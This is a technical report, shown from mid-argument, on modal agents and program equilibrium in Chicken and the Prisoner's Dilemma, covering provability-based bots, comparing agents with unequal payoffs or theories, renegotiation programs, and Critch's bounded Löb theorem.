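Copies that tried to pass this test would not do better. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* describes PerseveranceBot, a program for another game that at each rank makes the best reply to its opponent's move at the rank below. In Chicken, two copies would both swerve at one rank, both go straight at the next, and keep alternating forever. A modal agent's move must eventually settle, so PerseveranceBot is not a modal agent. Its move would settle if it stopped adjusting after N ranks, but whether the copies then swerved or crashed would depend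 on whether N was odd or even.

Two comparing agents are not in equilibrium even if the players choose programs instead of moves. If one player replaces its agent with a program that always goes straight, PA proves that this program goes straight. The other agent then gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so it swerves, and the new program gets 4. Modal UDT swerves against this program for the same reason.

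### CarefulBot and BoldBot

The LessWrong post *Modal Chicken* describes programs designed for this game. Its author presents it as a first attempt and allows at the end that all of it may be nonsense. The programs include *SwerveBot*, which always swerves, and *NerveBot*, which always goes straight. The author also looks for a program that swerves if and only if its opponent doesn't.

Taken literally, this rule cannot define a program. Two copies that followed it would have to make opposite moves, but copies always make the same move. As a reader of the post pointed out, the opponent's move must be inside □. There are two natural ways to put it there:

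- *CarefulBot* swerves unless PA proves that its opponent swerves: A ↔ ¬□B.
- *BoldBot* swerves only if PA proves that its opponent goes straight: A ↔ □¬B.

The post gave the name CarefulBot to what is here called BoldBot. The names used here are from the comments, where a reader objected that a program that goes straight unless it can prove that the other driver will too is hardly careful. Both programs go straight against SwerveBot and swerve against NerveBot, but they differ when they meet copies of themselves:

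| Rank | Two CarefulBots | Two BoldBots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | both go straight | both swerve |
| 1 | both swerve | both go straight |
| 2 | both swerve | both go straight |

Let A mean that the agent swerves. When CarefulBot plays a copy of itself, both make the same move, so its definition reduces to A ↔ ¬□A. This makes A the sentence "I am not provable", which is true, so both copies swerve. When BoldBot plays a copy of itself, its definition reduces to A ↔ □¬A, the same rule the chocolate agent follows with the reversed offer. BoldBot therefore swerves only if PA proves that the copies go straight. PA has no such proof, so they go straight and crash.

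Two BoldBots go straight, although the post claims that they swerve. The post argues by contradiction that if they went straight, PA would prove it, and they would therefore swerve. This argument fails because PA does not prove everything that is true about the two programs. PA+1 proves that they go straight, but PA does not, because they swerve at rank 0. The reader who found this mistake added that the claim must also be false. If both swerved, each would have a proof that the other goes straight, so PA would have proved something false.

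When BoldBot plays CarefulBot, BoldBot swerves and gets 1, while CarefulBot goes straight and gets 4. PA proves "if there is a proof that CarefulBot goes straight, BoldBot swerves" and "if there is a proof that BoldBot swerves, CarefulBot goes straight". These statements have the same form as those about two FairBots, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that both agents act this way.

### AstuteBot

The post also proposes a more complicated program, *AstuteBot*, which takes into account how its opponent would respond. The post describes each step of the program in words, followed by a formal paraphrase in brackets. A reader objected that the paraphrases differ in meaning from the descriptions, and could not tell what the program was supposed to do.

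If one goes by the words, AstuteBot goes straight if PA+2 proves both of these statements, and otherwise swerves:

1. If AstuteBot goes straight, PA+1 proves that it goes straight.
2. If PA+1 proves that AstuteBot goes straight, the opponent swerves.

A rank-by-rank check of this version confirms the post's claims that AstuteBot swerves against itself and NerveBot and goes straight against SwerveBot and BoldBot. PA+2 proves everything at ranks 0 to 2, so AstuteBot goes straight at those ranks. If the opponent is NerveBot, for example, this makes the second statement false at rank 2, and AstuteBot swerves from rank 3 on. All four results are the same if every search uses PA.

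The post compares AstuteBot's match against BoldBot with the agent-simulates-predictor problem. BoldBot can prove what AstuteBot will do, but can only use this knowledge to swerve.

The two statements together imply that if AstuteBot goes straight, its opponent swerves. AstuteBot therefore never crashes if PA+2 is sound, but NerveBot can still make it swerve.

### Four programs against each other

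FairBot from the Prisoner's Dilemma can also play Chicken, with swerving in place of cooperating. FairBot, CarefulBot, SwerveBot and NerveBot are then the four possible programs that ask only whether PA proves that the opponent swerves:

| Program | If PA proves that the opponent swerves | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| SwerveBot | swerve | swerve |
| NerveBot | go straight | go straight |
| CarefulBot | go straight | swerve |
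| FairBot | swerve | go straight |

The payoffs below were worked out for this report from these definitions. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | SwerveBot | NerveBot | CarefulBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwerveBot | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| NerveBot | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| CarefulBot | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| FairBot | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Most of these results follow directly from the definitions or from the earlier results about copies. The match between CarefulBot and FairBot takes longer to settle:

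| Rank | CarefulBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | goes straight | swerves |
| 1 | goes straight | goes straight |
| 2 | swerves | goes straight |
| 3 | swerves | goes straight |

At rank 0 PA proves everything, so each program acts as if it had a proof that the other swerves. CarefulBot therefore goes straight at rank 0, which means that from rank 1 on FairBot has no proof that CarefulBot swerves, so FairBot goes straight. Because FairBot goes straight at rank 1, from rank 2 on CarefulBot has no proof that FairBot swerves, so CarefulBot swerves. FairBot wins the match because neither program finds a proof that the other swerves, and without one FairBot goes straight and CarefulBot swerves.

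CarefulBot never crashes if PA is sound, because it goes straight only if PA proves that the other driver swerves. FairBot never swerves while its opponent goes straight, for the same reason that it is unexploitable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it crashes against NerveBot.

### Equilibria in the choice of program

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the moves made in a program equilibrium need not form a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game. Mutual swerving can therefore be stable when the players choose programs, though it is not when they choose moves directly.

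The payoff table gives the best replies to each program:

| Opponent | Best replies | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| SwerveBot | NerveBot, CarefulBot | 4 |
| NerveBot | SwerveBot, CarefulBot | 1 |
| CarefulBot | NerveBot, FairBot | 4 |
| FairBot | SwerveBot, FairBot | 3 |

Two programs are in equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other. There are three such pairs:

- NerveBot and SwerveBot, which get 4 and 1
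- NerveBot and CarefulBot, which also get 4 and 1
- FairBot and FairBot, which get 3 each

These pairs remain equilibria even if the players may submit any program. No program gets more than 1 against NerveBot or more than 4 in any match, so neither player in the pairs with NerveBot can gain by switching programs. Duclaux and colleagues show more generally that if two moves form a Nash equilibrium of the bare game, the programs that always make those moves, such as NerveBot and SwerveBot, form a program equilibrium. No program gets more than 3 against FairBot, because FairBot never swerves while the other program goes straight. A program gets 3 if both swerve and at most 1 if FairBot goes straight.

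Two FairBots are in equilibrium, but a designer loses nothing by switching to SwerveBot, which also gets 3 against FairBot. The other designer could then switch to NerveBot and get 4. PrudentBot removes this weakness. In Chicken, it swerves if PA proves that its opponent swerves against it and PA+1 proves that the opponent goes straight against NerveBot. SwerveBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot goes straight against it and SwerveBot gets only 1. PrudentBot still swerves against FairBot and copies of itself, so two PrudentBots are also in equilibrium.

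### Threats

Submitting NerveBot amounts to a threat, because the other program must either swerve, which gives NerveBot a payoff of 4, or go straight and crash. So no program can always avoid both crashing and giving in to threats, however much it can prove about its opponent.

This also limits the equilibria in which both players get 3. Each program in such an equilibrium must go straight against NerveBot, because otherwise the other player could submit NerveBot and get 4. CarefulBot, AstuteBot, the comparing agent and modal UDT all swerve against NerveBot, so none of them can be part of such an equilibrium.

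In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent loses nothing by punishing a program that always defects, because defecting is the best reply to it. In Chicken, a crash is the worst outcome for both drivers, so FairBot gets 0 against NerveBot when it could have got 1. *Modal Chicken* says the games differ because being exploited is better than mutual punishment in Chicken, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

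Programs that can randomise their moves can deter NerveBot while giving up less. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* describes a general method that starts from an equilibrium of the bare game and an outcome that is better for everyone. Each program does its part in the better outcome if it proves that the others do theirs, and otherwise plays its part in the equilibrium. Chicken has an equilibrium in which each driver swerves with probability 1/2 and gets 2 on average. Starting from this equilibrium, the program swerves if it proves that the other driver is certain to swerve, and otherwise tosses a coin. By Löb's theorem, two copies of this program both swerve and get 3 each, while NerveBot averages only 2 against it.

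With these payoffs, an even milder threat is enough. If the program falls back on swerving with probability 3/4, NerveBot averages 3, no more than it would get from mutual swerving. The program crashes a quarter of the time against NerveBot and averages 0.75, compared with 1 if it always swerved. If it went straight less often, a player would do better by submitting NerveBot than by settling for mutual swerving.

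None of this determines which equilibrium the drivers will choose. The method from *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* leads to mutual swerving if it starts from the equilibrium in which both drivers toss coins. If it starts from an equilibrium in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, it changes nothing, because no other outcome is better for both.

Barasz and colleagues' open problems include games with several reasonable equilibria. They say that the natural analogues of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem, but give no insight into how to solve it. In Chicken, each designer most prefers the equilibrium where their own program is NerveBot. The programs crash if both designers submit NerveBot, or if one submits NerveBot and the other FairBot, even though each of these programs is part of an equilibrium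 with some other program.

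## What happens when the players or their payoffs differ?

Two comparing agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even if one gains far more from cooperation than the other, as long as they have the same default action and search for proofs in the same theory. If their defaults differ, one agent exploits the other. If their theories differ, they may both defect, and in Chicken they may crash.

Nisan proved that comparing agents cooperate when both face the same payoffs, and left open what they do when the payoffs are unequal. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, one participant called the case of identical players with identical payoffs trivial, but said of unequal payoffs that "we have no foothold at all". A table with a few ranks is enough to find what comparing agents do when the payoffs are unequal.

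### Unequal payoffs

Suppose two comparing agents play any game in which each has two actions and a different payoff in each of the four cells. As comparing agents, each has a proof action and a default action. The *joint proof outcome* is the cell in which both take their proof actions, and the *joint default outcome* is the cell in which both take their default actions.

Whatever the payoffs are, the chicken rule makes both agents take their default actions at rank 0 and their proof actions at rank 1. At rank 2, □φ is true if φ held at both of those ranks, so each agent compares its payoff in the joint proof outcome with its payoff in the joint default outcome. The table shows the results, which were worked out for this report, like those in the other tables in this section.

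| Rank | Both prefer the joint proof outcome | Only the first agent prefers it | Neither prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | default, default | default, default | default, default |
| 1 | proof, proof | proof, proof | proof, proof |
| 2 | proof, proof | proof, default | default, default |
| 3 | proof, proof | default, default | default, default |
| 4 | proof, proof | default, default | default, default |

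If the agents have the same preference, their moves stay the same from rank 2 on. If only the first agent prefers the joint proof outcome, it takes its proof action alone at rank 2, and its payoff differs from the one that action gave it at rank 1. From rank 3 on, it can no longer prove what payoff its proof action gives, so it takes its default. The second agent never has a proof in favour of its proof action, so it also takes its default.

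The general result is that both agents take their proof actions if both prefer the joint proof outcome to the joint default outcome, and otherwise both take their default actions. The consistency of PA+1 is enough for this result if the agents' preferences agree. If they disagree, the moves settle one rank later, and the result needs the consistency of PA+2.

This answers Nisan's question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* assumes that both players have the same payoffs and that only the order of the payoffs matters. In the following version the payoffs are very unequal, but each player's are still in the usual order:

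| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 1,000 | 0, 1,001 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If cooperating is the proof action for both, both cooperate. If defecting is the proof action for both, neither prefers the joint proof outcome, so both cooperate by default. The first player gains 1 from cooperation and the second gains 999, but these amounts do not affect the choice. The agents do not bargain, because a comparing agent has no step at which it could hold out for a larger share.

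The result amounts to a vote in which leaving the joint default outcome requires both agents' consent. This decides the matter when each player wants a different outcome. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two people who delegate the choice of a meeting time to programs. In a version with two time slots, meeting in slot 1 gives them 3 and 1, meeting in slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and they get nothing if the programs choose different slots. Two comparing agents always meet in the slot that is their shared default, because one of the two always prefers it. (Each player gets 0 in two cells here, but the result needs only that the payoff of a player's proof action depends on the other's move.)

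The vote also has only two options, so the agents can miss an outcome that both prefer. Suppose each agent gets 2 if both take their default actions, 1 if both take their proof actions, 4 if only the first takes its proof action, and 0 if only the second does. The agents then get 2 each. If one designer had swapped the labels of their own agent's actions, the vote would have been between 4 and 0, and the agents would have got 4 each.

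Nisan also asked whether an agent can deduce the other's behaviour in a game where one player's payoff does not depend on what the other does. In PA it cannot, because the chicken rule prevents PA from proving what either agent does. As a result, an agent can miss a higher payoff. Suppose the first player gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, whatever the second does. The second has the usual payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both default to defecting. The first player cooperates because of its own payoffs, so the second could get 3 by defecting. But the second defects only at rank 0, where the first defects too. PA therefore proves that the second gets 1 if it defects and 2 if it cooperates, so the second cooperates and gets 2.

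### Different defaults

Now suppose the payoffs are the usual ones, but one agent defaults to cooperating and the other to defecting. The joint default outcome gives them 0 and 3 respectively, and the joint proof outcome gives them 3 and 0. They disagree about which is better, so both take their defaults.

| Rank | Agent that defaults to cooperating | Agent that defaults to defecting | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
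| 0 | cooperates | defects | 0, 3 |
| 1 | defects | cooperates | 3, 0 |
| 2 | defects | defects | 1, 1 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 3 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0, 3 |

The agent that defaults to cooperating gets the worst payoff in the game. PA proves that this agent gets 0 if it cooperates, but proves no exact payoff for defecting, which yields 3 at rank 1 and 1 at rank 2. Line 3 of the agent's definition therefore fails and the agent cooperates, even though PA can prove from the world's code that defecting yields at least 1. Against DefectBot, the same agent would defect and get 1, because PA can then prove both payoffs.

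The weaker test that a reader of Nisan's post proposed would prevent this. It needs only bounds on the payoffs. In the match above, an agent that defaults to cooperating and uses this test defects from rank 1 on. The other agent defects too, so each gets 1.

In Chicken, the agent whose default is to go straight gets 4 and the agent whose default is to swerve gets 1. They have the same preferences and reason in the same way, so who swerves depends only on their defaults. The test with bounds does not help, because going straight can yield as little as 0 and the agent has no proof that it yields more than swerving.

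Designers would therefore care which default they choose. If both submit comparing agents that use PA, the results are:

| Game | Both default to cooperating or swerving | Defaults differ | Both default to defecting or going straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 each | 0 for the agent that defaults to cooperating, 3 for the other | 2 each |
| Chicken | 3 each | 1 for the agent that defaults to swerving, 4 for the other | 3 each |

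In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a designer does better with an agent that defaults to defecting, whatever the other designer chooses. The agent gets 3 instead of 2 if the other agent defaults to cooperating, and 2 instead of 0 if the other defaults to defecting. For the same reason, a designer in Chicken does better with an agent that defaults to going straight. If both designers choose these defaults, neither loses anything, because the agents then have proofs in favour of cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma and swerving in Chicken. This fails if one agent uses a stronger theory than the other.

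### Different theories

One agent may search for proofs in PA and the other in PA+1. The agent that uses PA+1 ignores what happens at rank 0, so the chicken rule applies to it one rank later. It takes its default action at ranks 0 and 1 and its proof action at rank 2, and it compares payoffs from rank 3 on.

In the next table, both agents default to defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to going straight in Chicken. Each entry gives the move of the agent that uses PA, followed by the other agent's move.

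| Rank | Prisoner's Dilemma | Payoffs | Chicken | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | defect, defect | 1, 1 | straight, straight | 0, 0 |
| 1 | cooperate, defect | 0, 3 | swerve, straight | 1, 4 |
| 2 | defect, cooperate | 3, 0 | swerve, swerve | 3, 3 |
| 3 | defect, defect | 1, 1 | straight, straight | 0, 0 |
| 4 | defect, defect | 1, 1 | straight, straight | 0, 0 |

Two agents that both use PA, or both use PA+1, get 2 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 3 each in Chicken. If one designer replaces PA with PA+1, both agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, getting 1 each, and crash in Chicken.

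At rank 3 in Chicken, the agent that uses PA has no proof of what swerving yields, because swerving yields 1 at rank 1 and 3 at rank 2. It therefore goes straight by default. The agent that uses PA+1 considers only ranks 1 and 2, where going straight yielded 4 and swerving yielded 3, so it goes straight too. From then on, neither agent has a proof in favour of swerving.

The difference in theories does much less harm if the defaults are mild. In Chicken, if both agents default to swerving, both swerve from rank 3 on and get 3 each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both default to cooperating, both cooperate from rank 4 on and get 2 each. In all four cases, the agents take their defaults because they have no useful proofs about each other. Two FairBots, by contrast, can find the proofs they need even if they use different theories.

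The results still hold when the theories are more than one step apart. If the stronger agent uses PA+2 or a higher theory, the moves take longer to settle but end up the same.

Each kind of default thus protects designers against a different problem. An agent that defaults to defecting avoids exploitation by another comparing agent that uses the same theory, but if their theories differ, this default leads to mutual defection.

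The test with bounds does not resolve this. If both agents use it and default to cooperating, but the first uses PA and the second uses PA+1, the first cooperates and the second defects. PA+1 proves that the second agent gets at least 1 by defecting and at most 0 by cooperating, because at ranks 1 and higher the second agent cooperates only at rank 1, where the first defects. The bounds therefore cause exploitation here, although they prevent it when the agents' defaults differ.

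### Modal UDT with opposite search orders

Modal UDT has no chicken rule, but it has a search order. Suppose two drivers in Chicken use modal UDT, and each looks for proofs in PA that an action yields 4, then 3, then 1, then 0. For each payoff, the first driver checks swerving before going straight, and the second does the reverse.

| Rank | First driver | Second driver | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
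| 0 | swerves | goes straight | 1, 4 |
| 1 | goes straight | goes straight | 0, 0 |
| 2 | swerves | swerves | 3, 3 |
| 3 | goes straight | swerves | 4, 1 |
| 4 | default | default | depends on the defaults |
| 5 | default | default | depends on the defaults |

At rank 0, each driver's first check succeeds, so the first driver swerves and gets 1, while the second goes straight and gets 4. At rank 1, the first driver tries going straight because swerving yielded only 1 and it has not gone straight yet. The second goes straight again because that yielded 4, and they crash. At rank 2, the first driver has a proof that swerving yields 1, and the second still has the vacuous proof that swerving yields 4, so both swerve.

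At rank 3, swerving no longer has a single payoff for the first driver, and its only remaining proof is that going straight yields 0. The search ends with the payoff 0, so the driver acts on that proof and goes straight. The second driver has a proof that swerving yields 3, so it swerves.

By rank 4, all four outcomes of the game have occurred. Each action has had two different payoffs for each driver, so PA proves no statement of the form "if I take this action, I get this payoff". Every check therefore fails, and both drivers take their default actions at all higher ranks. If both default to swerving, they get 3 each. If both default to going straight, they crash. If their defaults differ, the driver who goes straight gets 4 and the one who swerves gets 1.

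The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma if one player checks cooperating first and the other checks defecting first. They also go through all four cells at ranks 0 to 3 and then take their defaults. If the default is to defect, they get 1 each, whereas two copies with the same search order would get 2 each.

Players who differ may have no provable payoffs, and the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives up in such cases. A reader suggested that it could instead count an action without a provable payoff as worth 0 and carry on. The author agreed that this would work as a program but would not call the result optimal. Actions without provable payoffs often arise in games between players in different positions, and the author did not want to give the impression of having a good solution for those games.

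### Can game theory follow from decision theory for one agent?

All the agents in this section use a decision procedure designed for a single agent, which treats the other player as part of the world. One might hope that a good enough procedure of this kind would lead to sensible behaviour in games without further assumptions. Slepnev's slides end with questions about this step from decision theory to game theory, including what an agent should want others to be able to prove about it and how "proof warfare" affects cooperation, bargaining and blackmail.

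In a 2018 forum exchange, the inventor of modal UDT advised giving up the hope that game theory would follow from a theory for one player. The other participant had imagined two agents with provability oracles in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules. One agent wants as many gliders as possible, small patterns that move across the grid, and the other wants as many honeycomb patterns as possible. The inventor expected the agents to be unpredictable to each other, and expected neither to find enough provable consequences to choose an action. The match between opposite search orders is a small example of this.

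The other participant thought that a single-agent theory should be enough, and proposed a program that uses a single-agent procedure to choose another program and then runs it. When the proposed program plays a copy of itself, both make the same move, so the best available result is mutual cooperation, which it can get by choosing to cooperate. FairBot and PrudentBot probably could not prove that it cooperates without assuming that its theory is consistent.

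This argument again relies on symmetry. The exchange also raised the problem of which division of the grid should count as mutual cooperation when the agents have different goals. One suggestion was that each agent might prove that the two are similar enough for their commitments to be linked. For example, if one agent commits to taking no more than 60 percent by its own measure, the other will have committed to taking no more than 80 percent by that same measure, which guarantees the first at least 20 percent. Nobody in the exchange showed how to prove such a link. For the agents in this section, a different search order or one extra axiom is enough to break the link between their moves.

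Nesov made a related suggestion in a comment on Nisan's post. An agent could choose a strategy that covers every payoff function it might have, as if it did not yet know its own. Agents with different payoffs would then choose the same strategy and could coordinate as copies of a single agent could. Nesov was not sure whether or how this would work in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Barasz and colleagues leave games with several reasonable outcomes as an open problem. They also mention a game in which three agents lose a fixed prize unless a majority agrees on how to divide it. They find it easier to imagine two agents cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma than three agreeing on a division.

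### What program equilibrium offers

Game theorists usually analyze these problems from the perspective of the people who choose the programs. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* in 2004. Lance Fortnow (2009) and Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010) then proved *folk theorems*, which describe all the outcomes that people can sustain by making such commitments.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* gives the general statement that programs can sustain any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are *feasible* if the players can get them from a cell of the game or a lottery over cells. They are *individually rational* if each player gets at least as much as they could get if the other player tried to minimize their payoff.

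With the payoffs used here, this minimum is 1 in both games. In Chicken, a driver can always get 1 by swerving, and an opponent who goes straight prevents the driver from getting more. Programs can therefore sustain payoffs of 3 each, 4 and 1, or 1 and 4, as well as lotteries over these. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they can sustain 2 each but not 0 and 3. The match in which a comparing agent gets 0 is not an equilibrium, because that agent's designer could have got at least 1 by submitting DefectBot.

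To sustain mutual swerving, for example, both players can submit a version of CliqueBot that swerves against its own code and otherwise goes straight. A player who submits a different program gets at most 1. The same method works for other outcomes, however unequal the payoffs, as long as both players get at least their minimum.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls equilibria that depend on identical code extremely fragile. Instead of searching for proofs like FairBot, a program can simulate its opponent. *εGroundedFairBot* cooperates with a small probability ε without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates its opponent and does what the simulated opponent does. The opponent may simulate it in turn, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without running another simulation, and the chain ends.

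With ε = 0.01, this takes about 100 runs on average. With three players, a program that simulates both of the others starts 2 − 2ε further runs on average. This is more than one whenever ε is below 1/2, so the number of runs tends to grow. The paper calls this a hydra of simulations.

A folk theorem describes which outcomes are possible, but not which of them will occur. Duclaux and colleagues study one way an outcome could be selected, using *replicator dynamics*, a model of a population in which programs that earn more than average become more common. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, these dynamics can lead to cooperative equilibria that do not exist in the bare game.

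How much the programs know about each other can also vary. A program may receive a probability distribution over possible opponent programs instead of the opponent's code. If this distribution always identifies the opponent, the setting is the usual one for program equilibrium. If it is the same for every opponent, the players are in effect playing the underlying game. In the experiments, with more information, equilibria could sustain more cooperation and the dynamics led to more of it.

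In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so choosing between these two is easier than choosing between going first and giving way in Chicken. The payoffs from the earlier matches between simple programs suggest that the result of the same dynamics in Chicken would depend on which programs are present at the start. SwerveBots and NerveBots earn the same average payoff, 2, when each makes up half of the population. In a population of FairBots and NerveBots, NerveBots always get 0, so FairBots take over and get 3 each.

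### Renegotiation between programs

Because an equilibrium is of little use to players who expect different ones, DiGiovanni and colleagues do not assume that the programs are in equilibrium. In their model, each player has beliefs about which program the other will submit and chooses the best program given those beliefs. They call the result a *subjective equilibrium*, and it can have a bad outcome even though the programs can read each other.

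Their version of the meeting game keeps the payoffs for slots 1 and 2 and adds a third slot, which gives both people 1. Each person may expect the other to submit a program that tries for its designer's favourite slot but gives in to a program whose choice is fixed. The best response is then to submit a program that always chooses one's own favourite slot. If both people do this, one program chooses slot 1, the other chooses slot 2, and the two people don't meet. In Chicken, two designers who each expect the other's program to give way would both submit NerveBot.

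DiGiovanni and colleagues propose *renegotiation programs* as a partial remedy. Such a program contains a default program and a rule that replaces some bad outcomes with outcomes that are at least as good for both players. It works as follows:

1. Check whether the opponent is also a renegotiation program. If not, run the default program.
2. If it is, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
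3. If both rules replace that outcome with the same better one, play one's part in the better outcome. Otherwise, do what the default program would have done.

If two designers in Chicken each wrote a program that uses NerveBot as the default and replaces a crash with mutual swerving, their programs would get 3 each. Against SwerveBot or CarefulBot, which do not renegotiate, each program would still go straight and get 4, as NerveBot would. The method would also help two comparing agents that default to going straight and use different theories, if their designers built them into programs of this kind and had an oracle to work out the default outcome.

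A player might fear that being willing to renegotiate weakens their bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that it doesn't if the player is certain that others will not punish this willingness. Not punishing it means that a program that does not end up renegotiating with the player's program treats it just as it would treat the player's default program. They find this assumption plausible because such a program would have no reason to respond differently, but the theorem does not rule out opponents who would.

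A harder problem is that both rules must specify the same better outcome. In Chicken, one designer may want to replace a crash with mutual swerving, while the other wants to replace it with the outcome that gives their own program a payoff of 4. The designers are then bargaining over the rule instead of the game. In a more flexible version, each program announces a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a fixed procedure chooses an outcome from the overlap that cannot be improved for one player without harming the other.

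The sets may depend on the opponent's program, so a player can add a modest outcome only when it is needed to reach agreement with a stubborn opponent. If the set were fixed, the player might end up with that outcome even against a generous opponent. The players must still use the same procedure for choosing from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare this to agreeing on a programming language, because neither player has a reason to prefer one procedure to another.

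The main theorem guarantees each player at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, those that cannot be improved for one player without harming another. In the meeting game this minimum is 1 for each player, so the players at least meet. The theorem assumes, among other things, that players are certain that others won't punish them for adding particular outcomes to their sets, and that players who are indifferent about adding an outcome add it.

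In Chicken, the efficient outcomes give the players 3 and 3, 4 and 1, or 1 and 4, so the minimum is again 1. SwerveBot also gets at least 1 against every opponent, but it can never get 4. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcomes in which one player exploits the other are also efficient, because any change would leave the exploiter worse off. The minimum is therefore 0, which guarantees nothing because it is the lowest payoff in the game.

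DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the minimum cannot be raised in general. In games where the players' interests partly conflict, there are always beliefs under which the players get no more than the minimum, even if their programs renegotiate repeatedly. The programs must also recognise each other as renegotiation programs from their code, so two designers who implement the same idea differently may still end up with a crash.

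## Do the results survive a limit on proof length?

Most of the results survive if the limit on proof length is large enough. The difficult cases are games in which one program must prove that another program's proof search fails.

Without an oracle, a program that takes a default action when it finds no proof needs a limit on the length of the proofs it checks. Slepnev objected to such limits because nothing in the decision problem determines them.

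A single agent with a chicken rule can still choose correctly when proof length is limited, according to an estimate worked out for this report. Suppose the agent chooses between $5 and $10, applies the chicken rule to proofs of at most k symbols, and looks for payoffs among proofs of at most j symbols. The correct proofs of the two payoffs have at most w symbols. If a proof of at most j symbols showed that taking the $10 pays 0, combining it with the correct proof would give a proof, of little more than j + w symbols, that the agent does not take the $10. If k is large enough to include this proof, the chicken rule makes the agent take the $10, so the theory has proved something false. Therefore, if the theory is sound, k is this large and j is at least w, the agent finds only the true payoffs and takes the $10.

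Slepnev's objection still applies, because w depends on the world. In a more complicated world, the correct proofs may be longer than j, and then the agent finds no payoffs to compare.

### Löb's theorem with a limit

The proof that two FairBots cooperate uses Löb's theorem, which sets no limit on the length of proofs. Let □[k]φ mean "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and let p be "both FairBots cooperate". If each FairBot searches only proofs of at most k symbols, PA proves □[k]p → p. Löb's theorem requires □p → p, which does not follow from the programs' code, because a proof of p might be too long for them to find.

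Andrew Critch proved a version that fills this gap in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use a slightly simpler form with four conditions on the proof system S:

- S can express every computable function.
- S can write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does.
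- S allows abbreviations inside proofs.
- If φ has a proof of n symbols, S can verify that proof in at most e·n symbols, where e is a constant.

Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be an increasing computable function that eventually exceeds every multiple of log k. The *parametric bounded Löb theorem* states that if, for some k₁,

S ⊢ for all k > k₁, □[f(k)]p(k) → p(k),

then there is a k₂ for which

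S ⊢ for all k > k₂, p(k).

A single proof establishes the conclusion for every k above k₂. Writing a particular k into this proof to obtain p(k) adds only some multiple of log k symbols. For large k, the resulting proof has far fewer than k symbols, so a program with limit k finds it. The ordinary theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, without bounding its length.

Critch's argument follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem and keeps count of the symbols. Here it is for f(k) = k, with g(k) = (log k)² as an intermediate limit:

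1. The diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) for which S proves ψ(k) ↔ (□[g(k)]ψ(k) → p(k)).
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. S can verify this in at most e·g(k) symbols. The two proofs together yield p(k), and for large k their combined length is below k.
3. By assumption p(k) is then true. So S proves □[g(k)]ψ(k) → p(k) for all large k, and this formula is equivalent to ψ(k).
4. Step 3 gives one proof of ψ(k) for all large k. Writing in a particular k costs a multiple of log k symbols, which is less than g(k) when k is large. So ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and p(k) follows.

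Step 4 would fail in the usual notation of PA. The numeral for k there is k applications of S to 0, so any proof that mentioned k would be longer than the limit.

Critch argued that real proof systems plausibly meet the condition on verification. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker form of it for a specific system based on PA, with a polynomial of degree 16 in place of e·n. This weaker bound is enough because the argument applies it only to very short proofs. Proving it takes up 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines of their Lean formalization, most of which language models wrote and Lean's kernel checked.

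None of this establishes how large k must be. With a polynomial of degree 16 and the g(k) used above, step 2 requires (log k)³² to be less than k, which holds only once k exceeds 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. (This calculation is the report's own, and it uses base-2 logarithms and ignores all constants.) The estimate is too crude to locate the true threshold, which may be much lower. Levine lists the size of the threshold as an open problem, and remarks that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would give a specific proof length that is enough, rather than only showing that one exists.

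### DUPOC and CUPOD

Critch and colleagues apply the theorem to programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. *DUPOC*, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a limit on proof length. It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. *CUPOD*, "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates.

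Against simple opponents, only the size of the limit matters. CUPOD with a limit of ten characters cooperates with DefectBot, because that is too few to prove that DefectBot defects. With a limit of a billion characters (about 200,000 pages), it finds the proof and defects.

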